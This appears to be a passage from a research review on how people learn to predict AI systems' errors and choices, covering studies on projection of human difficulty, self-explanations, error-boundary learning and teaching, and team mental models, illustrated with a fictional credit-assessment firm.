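Without feedback, participants on average expected an AI partner to beat their own estimated score by 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner to beat it by 0.8. With feedback, they revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Most of the bias was gone after fifteen rounds of true scores, but participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points above.

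To explain these estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method examiners use to separate a student's ability from a test's difficulty. In its simplest form, the expected score of person i on problem set j depends on *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ, ability minus difficulty. They fitted the same equation to the scores that participants predicted for their partners, which gave a perceived ability and a perceived difficulty, either of which may differ from the actual value.

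They then compared a version in which the partner has one general ability with a version in which it has a separate ability for each topic. The second version predicted participants' later estimates better, so participants noticed that an AI partner was stronger on some topics than on others. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After one round with a weak AI partner, participants lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. Halim would do the same if he saw the agent garble a balance sheet and stopped giving it court rulings.

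This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, where most answers had no effect on what people expected on other questions. The two results are compatible if people judge an AI system's general ability, and a score on 12 questions can change that judgment but a single answer usually can't. The trivia topics were also more alike than the survey's subjects, such as sitcoms and arithmetic.

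People also relied less on how they thought they had done themselves when they judged an AI partner than when they judged a human one. Participants without feedback who thought they had done badly on a set expected a human partner to have done badly too, but hardly lowered their expectations of an AI partner.

These numbers describe people's views of AI about two months after ChatGPT came out. A leading model in 2026 would get nearly all such questions right, so an expectation that was too high in 2023 might now be correct, even if no one has learned anything about where models fail.

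### What people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for some of these errors, which they call human projection. When people judge other people, they assume that a more able person does better on every task in a field and that everyone finds the same tasks hard. Failing an easy task is then a sign of low ability, and passing a hard one is a sign of high ability. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions. The trouble starts when people apply them to an AI system using their own sense of what is hard. In the model Dreyfuss and Raux propose, the difficulty a person perceives is

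λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where δ_H is how hard the task is for humans, δ_A is how hard it is for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person projects.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. How hard people found a problem barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, since ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

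The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it an 80% chance of being correct on average, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the problems that people find easiest and 65% on the hardest, so asking them only for an overall success rate would have made their mental models look more accurate than they were. They also updated as the theory predicts, gaining more confidence after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and losing more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. The pattern was weaker for failures than for successes.

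In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both of two sets of problems. Humans were right 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other, so the best policy was to give the first set to humans and the second to the AI. Of those who saw the AI with a name and a typewriter-style display, 55% ended up choosing that policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Giving everything to the AI would have lowered accuracy only from 72% to 66%, but presentation still affected how people generalized, even when they had plenty of evidence.

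Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents real answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, explaining where to install one is a more understandable mistake than recommending a brand of baby food. Parents who saw the less understandable mistakes were less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles (39% against 49%), even though most of Dewey's answers are good. They were also less likely to use the chatbot afterwards, but that comparison rests on about 6 people against 15.

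A newer experiment found no significant difference in how much people valued an AI tool after it failed on easy tasks rather than hard ones, although one would expect easy failures to matter more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, varying how many attempts failed and whether the failures came on simple or complicated diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. They bid less after seeing more errors, 27 cents after one and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

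This doesn't refute projection. On a questionnaire, participants who had seen easy failures became more pessimistic about how useful AI would be to them, and those who rarely follow AI news bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. Bids may also be an insensitive measure. With a 50-cent prize, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25, so one would expect bids to fall by about 20 cents, but they fell by 6. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about those instructions may have affected their bids. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind errors no human would make as long as the pattern is obvious, as it is with a calculator. This leaves open whether users can learn a less obvious pattern.

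Projection sometimes works. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and had human experts rate how feasible and how difficult each prediction was. The models were more accurate on predictions that experts considered feasible and less difficult, so an expert who projected would have anticipated the models' performance quite well. What people find hard helps predict a model's errors in some fields but not in others, and users can't tell which fields those are without checking.

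### Predicting a choice from an explanation

People need to predict a model's choices as well as whether its answers will be correct. If Piet asks the agent to recommend a credit limit for a company with good sales and a pending lawsuit, there may be no right answer, but he would still like to know whether it will recommend a high or low limit. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People seem to expect a model to make the same choices as humans, just as they expect it to find the same tasks difficult.

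Asking a model for its reasons might help people predict what it will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a test of whether such reasons help, called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, a reader should infer that it would also say penguins can fly. Asking the model about penguins tests that inference. An explanation's precision is the share of such inferences that match the model's answers. Its generality is the variety of questions for which it lets a reader predict the model's answers. Generality matters because an explanation that covers only one further case isn't much use.

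With yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's between 81% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where few people eat pork. Although this explanation was accurate about Morocco, it was misleading about GPT-4, which answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.

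People couldn't spot the misleading explanations by how sensible they sounded. The correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it was 0.01. Chen and colleagues point out that training models to give explanations people like may therefore not make the models more predictable.

A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped, though, because readers might have predicted the answers just as well without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without its explanation and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each condition, the two-percentage-point gain in accuracy is about the size of the sampling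 error in either figure.

Hong and Roth consider this a modest gain. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Others misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Two other 2026 studies, both with newer models, have conflicting results on whether explanations help prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a benefit for models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though in a test with a smaller model the benefit shrank as the new case differed more from the original. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no benefit for two Qwen models whose explanations concerned odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Training those models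 to explain themselves better made the strongest predictors do worse, because the models then gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Explanations may work better for routine decisions than for surprising ones, which are the ones users most need help with.

In both studies, however, other language models made the predictions. Hong and Roth found that a model's predictions agreed with their volunteers' only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so an explanation that helps one model predict another may not help Ruth much.

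### What an agent will read, change or send

People who use agents have to predict actions as well as answers. Before Ruth lets the agent work in a customer's folder, she needs to know which files it will open, whether it will change any of them, and what data will leave the firm's computers.

Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. She is applying a fact about Git to the agent. Programmers often list files with passwords there, but listing a file does not block access to it. A program running under her account can usually open any file she can, and whether a particular agent skips the listed files depends on how its makers built it. The agent could leak the passwords and still find a bug, fix it and report the fix accurately. Someone who scored her predictions by whether the agent succeeded would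 then count them as correct, despite the leak. Sanchez and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not estimate how many programmers hold this belief.

Even a test of predictions about the right action can miss the error if the action is rare. Suppose the agent sends out a confidential file once in every 200 tasks, and Halim thinks it never does. He is right 99.5% of the time. If he states a probability of zero, his squared error is 0.005², or 0.000025, which no practical experiment would detect. But at a firm that handles 1,000 assessments a year, he would fail to predict about five leaks a year. Researchers would have to weight such errors by how serious they are, as Vafa and colleagues do with α, or ask people directly whether the agent could ever send a confidential file.

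In one respect, an agent's actions are easier to study than its answers, because nobody has to judge whether a credit assessment was good. If the firm logs every file the agent opens and everything it sends, a researcher can show Halim a task, ask him what the agent will open and send, and check his prediction against the log.

### Will better models be easier to predict?

Some of these problems will fade as models improve. If the agent reads 99% of reports correctly, anyone who always predicts success is right 99% of the time. GPT-4's explanations were also more precise than GPT-3.5's. The studies in which people predicted a real model used GPT-4o or an older model, so they don't measure how well people predict the models of late 2026.

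But someone who always predicts success can't identify the one report in a hundred that the model gets wrong. People's predictions can even get worse as models become more accurate, if their expectations lag behind. A leading model today would solve nearly all of the school problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used. Someone who still gave it a 65% chance of solving the hardest ones would be about 35 points too low, compared with about 15 points in 2023.

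Better models still fail in places people would not expect. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports how six models did on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. These puzzles are hardly typical office work, but anyone who judged the two models by their mathematics or code would have predicted much higher scores. The six models also tended to solve different puzzles, so knowing one model's weaknesses would have helped little in predicting another's.

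The economist Joshua Gans gives a theoretical reason to expect this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). A model can be good on average but unreliable on some tasks, and users care about its reliability on their own. In his analysis, users run into weak spots more often than the average suggests, just as a passenger who arrives at a random time is likely to land in one of the longer gaps between buses. When there are many kinds of task, or reliability changes sharply from one to the next, even a sophisticated user is slow to learn where the weak spots are.

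Users' own choices can slow this down further. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people often see results only for the option they chose. If Piet stops giving the agent bankruptcy cases after one bad draft, he won't find out that the next version handles them well. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) estimated by simulation that ChatGPT's usefulness to a slow learner would have to rise by roughly 300% to 1,000% before that user was no more likely than a fast learner to get stuck with a mistaken belief. The estimate comes from two representative users, so its rough size matters more than the exact figures.

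People also respond to a better model by giving it harder work. Once the agent handles ordinary accounts reliably, Ruth will probably try it on companies in bankruptcy, where she has seen less of its work. Accuracy may also be irrelevant to predicting an agent's actions. A more capable agent might search a folder more thoroughly, which would make it more likely to open the file of passwords that its user thinks it cannot see.

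## How people learn a model's errors, from experience and from teaching

Ruth could find out where the agent goes wrong by working with it, or someone could tell her. Either way, the difficulty depends partly on the three properties that Bansal and colleagues call parsimony, stochasticity and task dimensionality.

### What makes errors easy to learn

An error boundary is parsimonious if you can describe it with a short rule, such as "the agent misreads reports with restated figures". A medical system that errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure has a less parsimonious boundary, because its rule has two clauses with two conditions each.

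An error boundary is stochastic if the rule doesn't cleanly separate mistakes from correct answers. If the agent misreads nine in ten reports with restated figures, Ruth's rule is still useful but sometimes wrong. Errors can also look random to a user when they aren't, because the system may respond to features she can't see. Two reports that look alike to Ruth may differ in a hidden detail of the file that causes the agent to misread one of them.

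Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case, such as a report's length, language and currency.

A small example shows how these properties affect learning. Suppose a system sorts objects that differ in size, colour and shape, and it makes a mistake on a small red circle. Seven rules fit this mistake, because the system might fail on objects that are small, red, circular, or any combination of these. If it then gets a small blue square right, the user can rule out "everything small". But if the boundary is stochastic, so that the system sometimes succeeds on objects it is bad at, one success doesn't rule out any of the seven. With ten features instead of three, the first mistake would fit 1,023 rules.

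### Learning from Marvin's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with a game in which an AI system called Marvin inspects objects on an assembly line for defects. For each object, the player either accepts Marvin's answer or presses a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, while computing earns nothing, so it pays to accept only when Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. The game generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't become good inspectors themselves and could only make money by learning when Marvin was wrong.

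The researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the game. They tracked simple regret, the best reward available on a round minus the reward the player earned. Average simple regret fell as the game went on, so players were learning. The researchers removed the worst-performing quarter of workers to get rid of spam, but some of those workers may have tried to learn and failed, so the averages probably make learning look easier than it was.

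One player's record shows how uneven learning can be. In her version, Marvin failed only on small circles, whatever their colour. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. She later learned to override those too, but then made another mistake on a small red circle. It took her about 45 rounds to treat all small circles alike, and she played almost perfectly from then on.

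Her early belief was over-fitted, meaning it left out some of the cases where Marvin failed. An over-general belief includes too many cases, such as all small objects. In this game, an over-fitted belief costs a player 16 cents each time it leads her to accept a wrong verdict, while an over-general one costs only the 4 cents she could have earned by accepting a right one. But the over-general belief may be harder to correct. Computing pays nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so an overcautious player can't tell from her payments that she could accept more verdicts.

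Players earned more when one combination of two features described all of Marvin's mistakes than when the rule needed two such combinations. They generally earned less as the number of features grew. But a longer rule is not always harder to learn. With the number of features held constant, players did better when the combination had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific, as "small red circles" is more specific than "circles".

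Learning also depended on how random Marvin's errors were. In versions where Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. In another version, where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, that share stayed close to 50% and hardly improved.

The payments may explain some of this failure. When Marvin was wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its verdict on one of them earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. When Marvin was always right about those objects, accepting earned 4 cents, so players in the noisy version had much less to gain from learning the rule. Even so, the result is discouraging for users of language models, which resemble the noisy version of Marvin in that the agent sometimes gets an ordinary report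 wrong and often gets a difficult one right.

Researchers have done little to follow this up. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Learning when to pay for a translator

Marvin's objects had a few clear features, and its verdicts were either right or wrong. Translations can be wrong in many ways, some of which don't matter to the reader. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants worked with passages of spoken French and a machine's English translation, deciding which sentences to keep and which to send to a professional translator. Another program then used the resulting passage to answer a multiple-choice question, so participants couldn't make up for a bad translation with their own general knowledge.

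A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence the participant sent to the translator. In a four-sentence passage, the deduction was 3 points per sentence, so sending all four left nothing. A wrong answer lost 6 points. Eleven of the 16 passages contained a translation error that led the program to the wrong answer, so a participant who never used the translator would have scored −6, and one who sent every sentence would have scored 0. The average score was 45.

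Simple regret fell over the 16 passages, but not for everyone. Participants with intermediate French improved fastest. Fluent speakers did well from the start and had the highest average score, 57. Regret rose among those with basic French because they tended to send extra sentences to the translator to avoid the penalty. Practice seems to have done little to help people who couldn't compare the translation with the original.

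Participants were quickest to learn from incomplete or unnatural sentences, and from places where noise or similar-sounding words had confused the system. Those with basic or intermediate French also did relatively well with rare words and names from the beginning. Participants had the most trouble using a passage's topic as a clue. The system translated passages about sport worse than those about science, but participants rarely used this, even though they knew every passage was about one or the other.

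Halim can't count on clumsy sentences to reveal the agent's mistakes. Noticing that the agent handles some industries worse than others would help him more, but Han and colleagues found that kind of clue the hardest to learn.

They also tested two kinds of help. A third of the participants saw the system's transcript of the audio, a third saw possible errors highlighted in the English text, and the rest had no help. The table gives average scores by level of French, with the share of questions the program answered correctly in the last column.

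| Help | Basic | Intermediate | Fluent | All | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

A transcript can show where the system misheard the speaker, so the reader can see why an error happened as well as where. Intermediate speakers scored much higher with a transcript. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from six people with transcripts and five without. Everyone else scored lower with a transcript. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers may have read the transcript instead of listening carefully.

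Highlighting produced the most correct answers and the lowest scores. Participants often sent any highlighted sentence to the translator, even when the error was irrelevant to the question. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it was over-reliance on the highlighting rather than on the translation. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a participant who sent every sentence to the translator would have got all 16 answers right without learning anything about the system.

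### How regular are current models' mistakes?

Marvin's errors were designed, but nobody chooses a language model's error boundary. The best recent evidence on how regular these boundaries are comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

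The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations within a family. Part of this drop is expected even if mistakes are random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

Given four tries, the same five models got at least one answer right in every family, so a user couldn't identify any family that a model always got wrong. In Bansal's terms, their error boundaries are stochastic, and often a user can't see any difference between the questions a model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Weaker models were far less consistent. For the least consistent of the 18, the share of families it got right at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time.

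The exam probably makes models look stranger than they are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. On a random sample of easy office tasks, models would probably make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them would be mistakes people expect.

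The errors do have one broad pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Ruth would be over-generalizing if she concluded that the agent is bad with pictures. In *FlowBench* (2026), leading models judged distances in an image better than people did, though the comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. People answered 71% of the questions about distance thresholds correctly, and two participants said that judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural. A user who stopped showing the agent any pictures would lose some of its more useful abilities.

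### Too few mistakes to learn from

Users of a reliable agent get few chances to learn where it fails. Suppose one report in 20 has restated figures and the agent misreads a fifth of those, or one report in 100. If Ruth checked 100 reports in full, she would have a 37% chance of seeing no such mistake. If she checked only one report in five, she would see her first after an average of 500 reports.

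She couldn't learn much from a single mistake, either. The report might also have been unusually long, in Portuguese, or badly scanned, and she would need several more examples to tell which of these caused the mistake. She would also run into unrelated mistakes, each with its own possible causes. If the agent were worse and misread every report with restated figures, she would see one example in every 20 reports and could work out the rule much sooner.

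Learning a model's errors tends to look easier in experiments than it is at work. Marvin's players got feedback after each decision. In the trivia study, people revised their estimates quickly at first, and those who learned both true scores saw them after every set. Ruth finds out that a figure was wrong only if she looks it up, or perhaps months later if a customer fails to pay. By then the vendor may have replaced the version that made the mistake.

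Bansal and colleagues suggest giving users a scratchpad that records and summarizes the errors they have seen. This might help users cope with a more complicated error boundary than they could remember. The scratchpad would help with forgetting, but it could only contain mistakes that somebody had noticed.

### Teaching people the pattern

A firm could also run the agent on thousands of old reports whose figures it has already checked, look for patterns in the mistakes, and teach those patterns to its staff. Knowing what people already understand helps a firm decide what to teach. Brachman and colleagues studied what 24 participants from a large international technology company knew and wanted to know about a chatbot that can act on users' behalf. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) describes this work as a study of how people interact with such systems and evaluate their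 outputs.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated most of the process of finding and teaching such patterns. Later researchers divide it into four stages:

1. Run the AI system on a set of test cases and separate its correct answers from its mistakes.
2. Have a program find groups of similar cases and describe each group in words.
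3. Turn the descriptions into advice on when to use the system, and teach people this advice with practice questions.
4. Test whether the teaching worked.

In their version of the second stage, a program converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers, and then searches for clusters where people's existing habits lead to mistakes. If people already ignore the AI system on a group of cases where it fails, the program has nothing to correct. To learn those habits, the researchers first had people do the task alone and then with the AI system but without any lessons.

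A language model then describes each cluster. The program searches for a case outside the cluster that fits the description and a case inside that doesn't. The language model uses both to write a better description. For one cluster of night-time pictures of empty highways, the first description mentioned the darkness and the weather but not the lack of cars. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description referred to an "uncongested" highway.

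In each lesson, people try one case and find out whether they and the AI system were right. They then read the description and the advice, and can look through similar cases. At the end they repeat any lessons they got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues supplied the descriptions because only half of the participants in an earlier study had worked out accurate ones for themselves. The participants who had done so performed significantly better than the others.

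The lessons helped people use a program that detects traffic lights in blurred street pictures. People using the program were right 77.2% of the time without lessons and 82.6% of the time with them. The score with lessons was also higher than that of the program alone (79.0%) or people alone (78.5%). A third group took simpler lessons based on clusters from a different method and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that their clusters were responsible for the better result, but with about 50 people in each group, the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lessons could easily be due to chance.

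With a language model, the lessons made no clear difference. People who answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. Given the sampling error, the lessons could have done anything from lowering accuracy by about 5 percentage points to raising it by about 4. Participants who had no lessons but saw the advice next to each question it applied to did worse, if anything, at 69.8%.

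Mozannar and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-3.5 was much better at these questions than people were (72.9% against 52.8%), so people had little to add. Its answers also came with one-sentence explanations that often expressed uncertainty, so people already had a clue about when to doubt it. The comparison was also demanding, because even people who took no lessons had read a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

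### Are there patterns worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, went through the four stages to find out what had gone wrong. They began by asking whether language models' mistakes form patterns that are worth teaching at all, and proposed two measures for deciding. Let G be a group of test cases, W all the cases the model gets wrong and C all the cases it gets right. Then

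coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|.

Coverage is the share of all the model's mistakes that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of mistakes in the group divided by the number of correct answers in it.

Suppose the firm tests the agent on 200 old reports and it misreads 40. Of the 24 reports with restated figures, it misreads 16 and gets 8 right, so restated figures have a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 2. Of the 120 reports longer than 100 pages, it misreads 32 and gets 88 right, so length has a higher coverage of 80% but an error ratio of only 0.36. If Ruth stopped using the agent for long reports, she would avoid most of its mistakes but also lose 88 correct readings.

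Stringham and colleagues counted a group as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one case in three wrong. They looked at exam questions sorted by subject and 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five teachable groups, which covered 37.6% of its mistakes. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of about 89% of its mistakes.

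These counts exclude one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have distorted the analysis. If that result was real, it would have been the easiest pattern to teach.

Current models probably have even fewer groups that pass this test. Visual questions account for 73% of the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, but the best models must have a low error ratio on them. If half the questions involved images, a model that got 3% of all questions wrong would get about 4% of the visual ones wrong, for an error ratio of about 0.05. Telling people not to use the model for pictures would be bad advice, and even telling them to check its answers about pictures would mean checking about 23 answers to catch one mistake. Stringham and colleagues note that a low cutoff can still make sense where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, or for finding the rare weaknesses of very accurate models.

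They next tested whether programs can find the teachable patterns. Another language model scored how well each program's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all of a model's mistakes and ask what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The method that Mozannar and colleagues used never scored above 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important, so that method may have given their participants poor lessons about GPT-3.5.

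GPT-4o's single pattern was no easier to find than GPT-3.5's five. The scores measure only whether a method finds the known patterns, so a program that also listed several false ones would lose no points, even though its users would learn incorrect rules.

### Predicting mistakes without getting more answers right

The fourth stage may also have missed some learning. Mozannar and colleagues measured how often people answered correctly with the model's help, but people can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

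Their own figures show how this could happen. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-3.5 would get 729 right and 271 wrong. Suppose a person learns to suspect 60% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, which is much better than guessing. She then answers the suspect questions herself and, like the average participant working alone, gets 52.8% of them right. She corrects 86 of the 163 wrong answers she suspected, but she also spoils 86 of the 182 right ones. Her accuracy stays at 72.9%, exactly what it would have been if she had accepted everything. (This assumes that she does equally well on both kinds of question. She probably does worse on the ones GPT-3.5 gets wrong, so she would need to be even better at spotting them.)

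Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the model for a question. Their 20 participants judged 20 exam questions, studied the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had generated, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved, and the average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. Participants without a graduate background in computer science gained more than those with one (20 percentage points versus 11).

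The study had no comparison group that skipped the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same questions twice. It also didn't measure how many questions people got right with the model's help, so the contrast between better predictions and unchanged accuracy comes from two experiments with different participants. The researchers recruited doctoral students and their friends after a pilot with six online workers, only two of whom they trusted to have understood the task. The lessons might work less well for people who pay less attention.

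Participants also got much worse in some subjects, despite the average gain. The table shows, for selected subjects, how often participants correctly judged whether to use the model.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fit none of the lessons | 0% | 63% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
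| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions name nearly all the subjects in which participants improved. Where participants got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions too broadly, to questions that weren't clearly covered, much as a player might see Marvin fail on small circles and stop trusting it with anything small. More precise descriptions might prevent some of these errors, but people would still have to recognize which questions a description covers.

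## Whether teammates come to hold the same picture of the model

Studies of how people learn a model's errors follow one person at a time, so they don't show whether people who work together end up with the same mental model. Ruth, Halim and Piet could come to agree about the agent because they started with the same beliefs after reading the same announcement, because they saw it make the same mistakes, or because they talked to each other about it. Any of these could also lead them to agree on something false.

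### Starting with the same beliefs

People who have never met already agree about language models to some extent. They generalize from a model's answers in similar ways, and many expect it to struggle with whatever people find hard. What they hear about AI could add to this agreement.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested how much a short video can change people's view of language models. They had 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video explained how a language model predicts the next word, one showed what people can use it for, and one presented it as a companion. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how fully language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions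 or remembering things. Ratings averaged 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else.

The videos had the same effect on beliefs in a second experiment, in which 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. But the videos did not detectably change how much people relied on Theta overall. The only difference was that people who had seen the video about predicting words relied on Theta less when its answers were inconsistent.

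A message can therefore move a whole group's beliefs in one direction without making its members agree more. If everyone's rating rises by a third of a point, the differences between them stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared group averages, not how much people within each group differed. They also found that watching any video made people more confident in their ratings, so a briefing might make teammates more confident without reducing their disagreement.

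A label can have a similar effect. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate with Large Language Models* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025), 778 people worked online with a commercial language model, which the researchers presented as either a tool or a teammate. People trusted the "teammate" more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. However, people's earlier experience with AI still predicted how they saw their AI teammate, so sharing a label didn't remove the differences between them.

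People can use the same metaphor for agents but expect different things from them. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters of Multi-Agent Generative AI Tools*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who were early users of tools in which several agents divide up a job. The developers described these tools as "teams" of specialists, such as assistants and reviewers, a metaphor they may have picked up at Microsoft or from the tools themselves. They also described agents that got stuck in unproductive loops or passed errors along to one another. Naik and colleagues did not measure how much the developers agreed, and two developers who both talk about a "reviewer" agent could easily disagree about which errors it will catch.

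### Seeing the same results

Experience with a model should be a better guide than a briefing, because experience depends on what the model does. Suppose Ruth thinks the agent reads 90% of reports from a new industry correctly and Halim thinks it reads 50%, and each is as confident as if they had already checked ten reports. The true rate is 60%. They then both check the same 20 reports and find that the agent read 12 correctly. Ruth's new estimate is (9 + 12)/30, or 70%, and Halim's is (5 + 12)/30, or 57%. The gap between them has fallen from 40 percentage points to 13, and their average error has fallen from 20 points to 7.

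Now suppose they check nothing and count a reading as correct if it looks plausible, as 18 of the 20 do. Ruth's estimate stays at 90% and Halim's rises to 77%. The gap is again 13 points, but their average error rises to 23 points. People who see the same results come to agree just as quickly when they misjudge those results.

Colleagues also rarely see the same 20 reports. Each has their own conversations with the model, and what they expect can affect how they use it and therefore what they see.

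### The overselling experiment

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether using a model overcomes people's different starting beliefs about it. Each of 162 online workers used one of six language models, three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. Beforehand, they read a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they were about to use, a third about a stronger one (for example, reading about GPT-5 before using GPT-3.5), and a third about a weaker one.

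Before they used the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated it 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use, while those who had read a deflated one rated it 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. For perceived intelligence, the ratings were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations.

People within each group still differed a lot. Based on the reported standard deviations, two people picked at random from the same group would differ by about 0.7 points on the usefulness scale, nearly three times the gap between the groups' averages. Some of that difference is probably because some people give more generous ratings than others.

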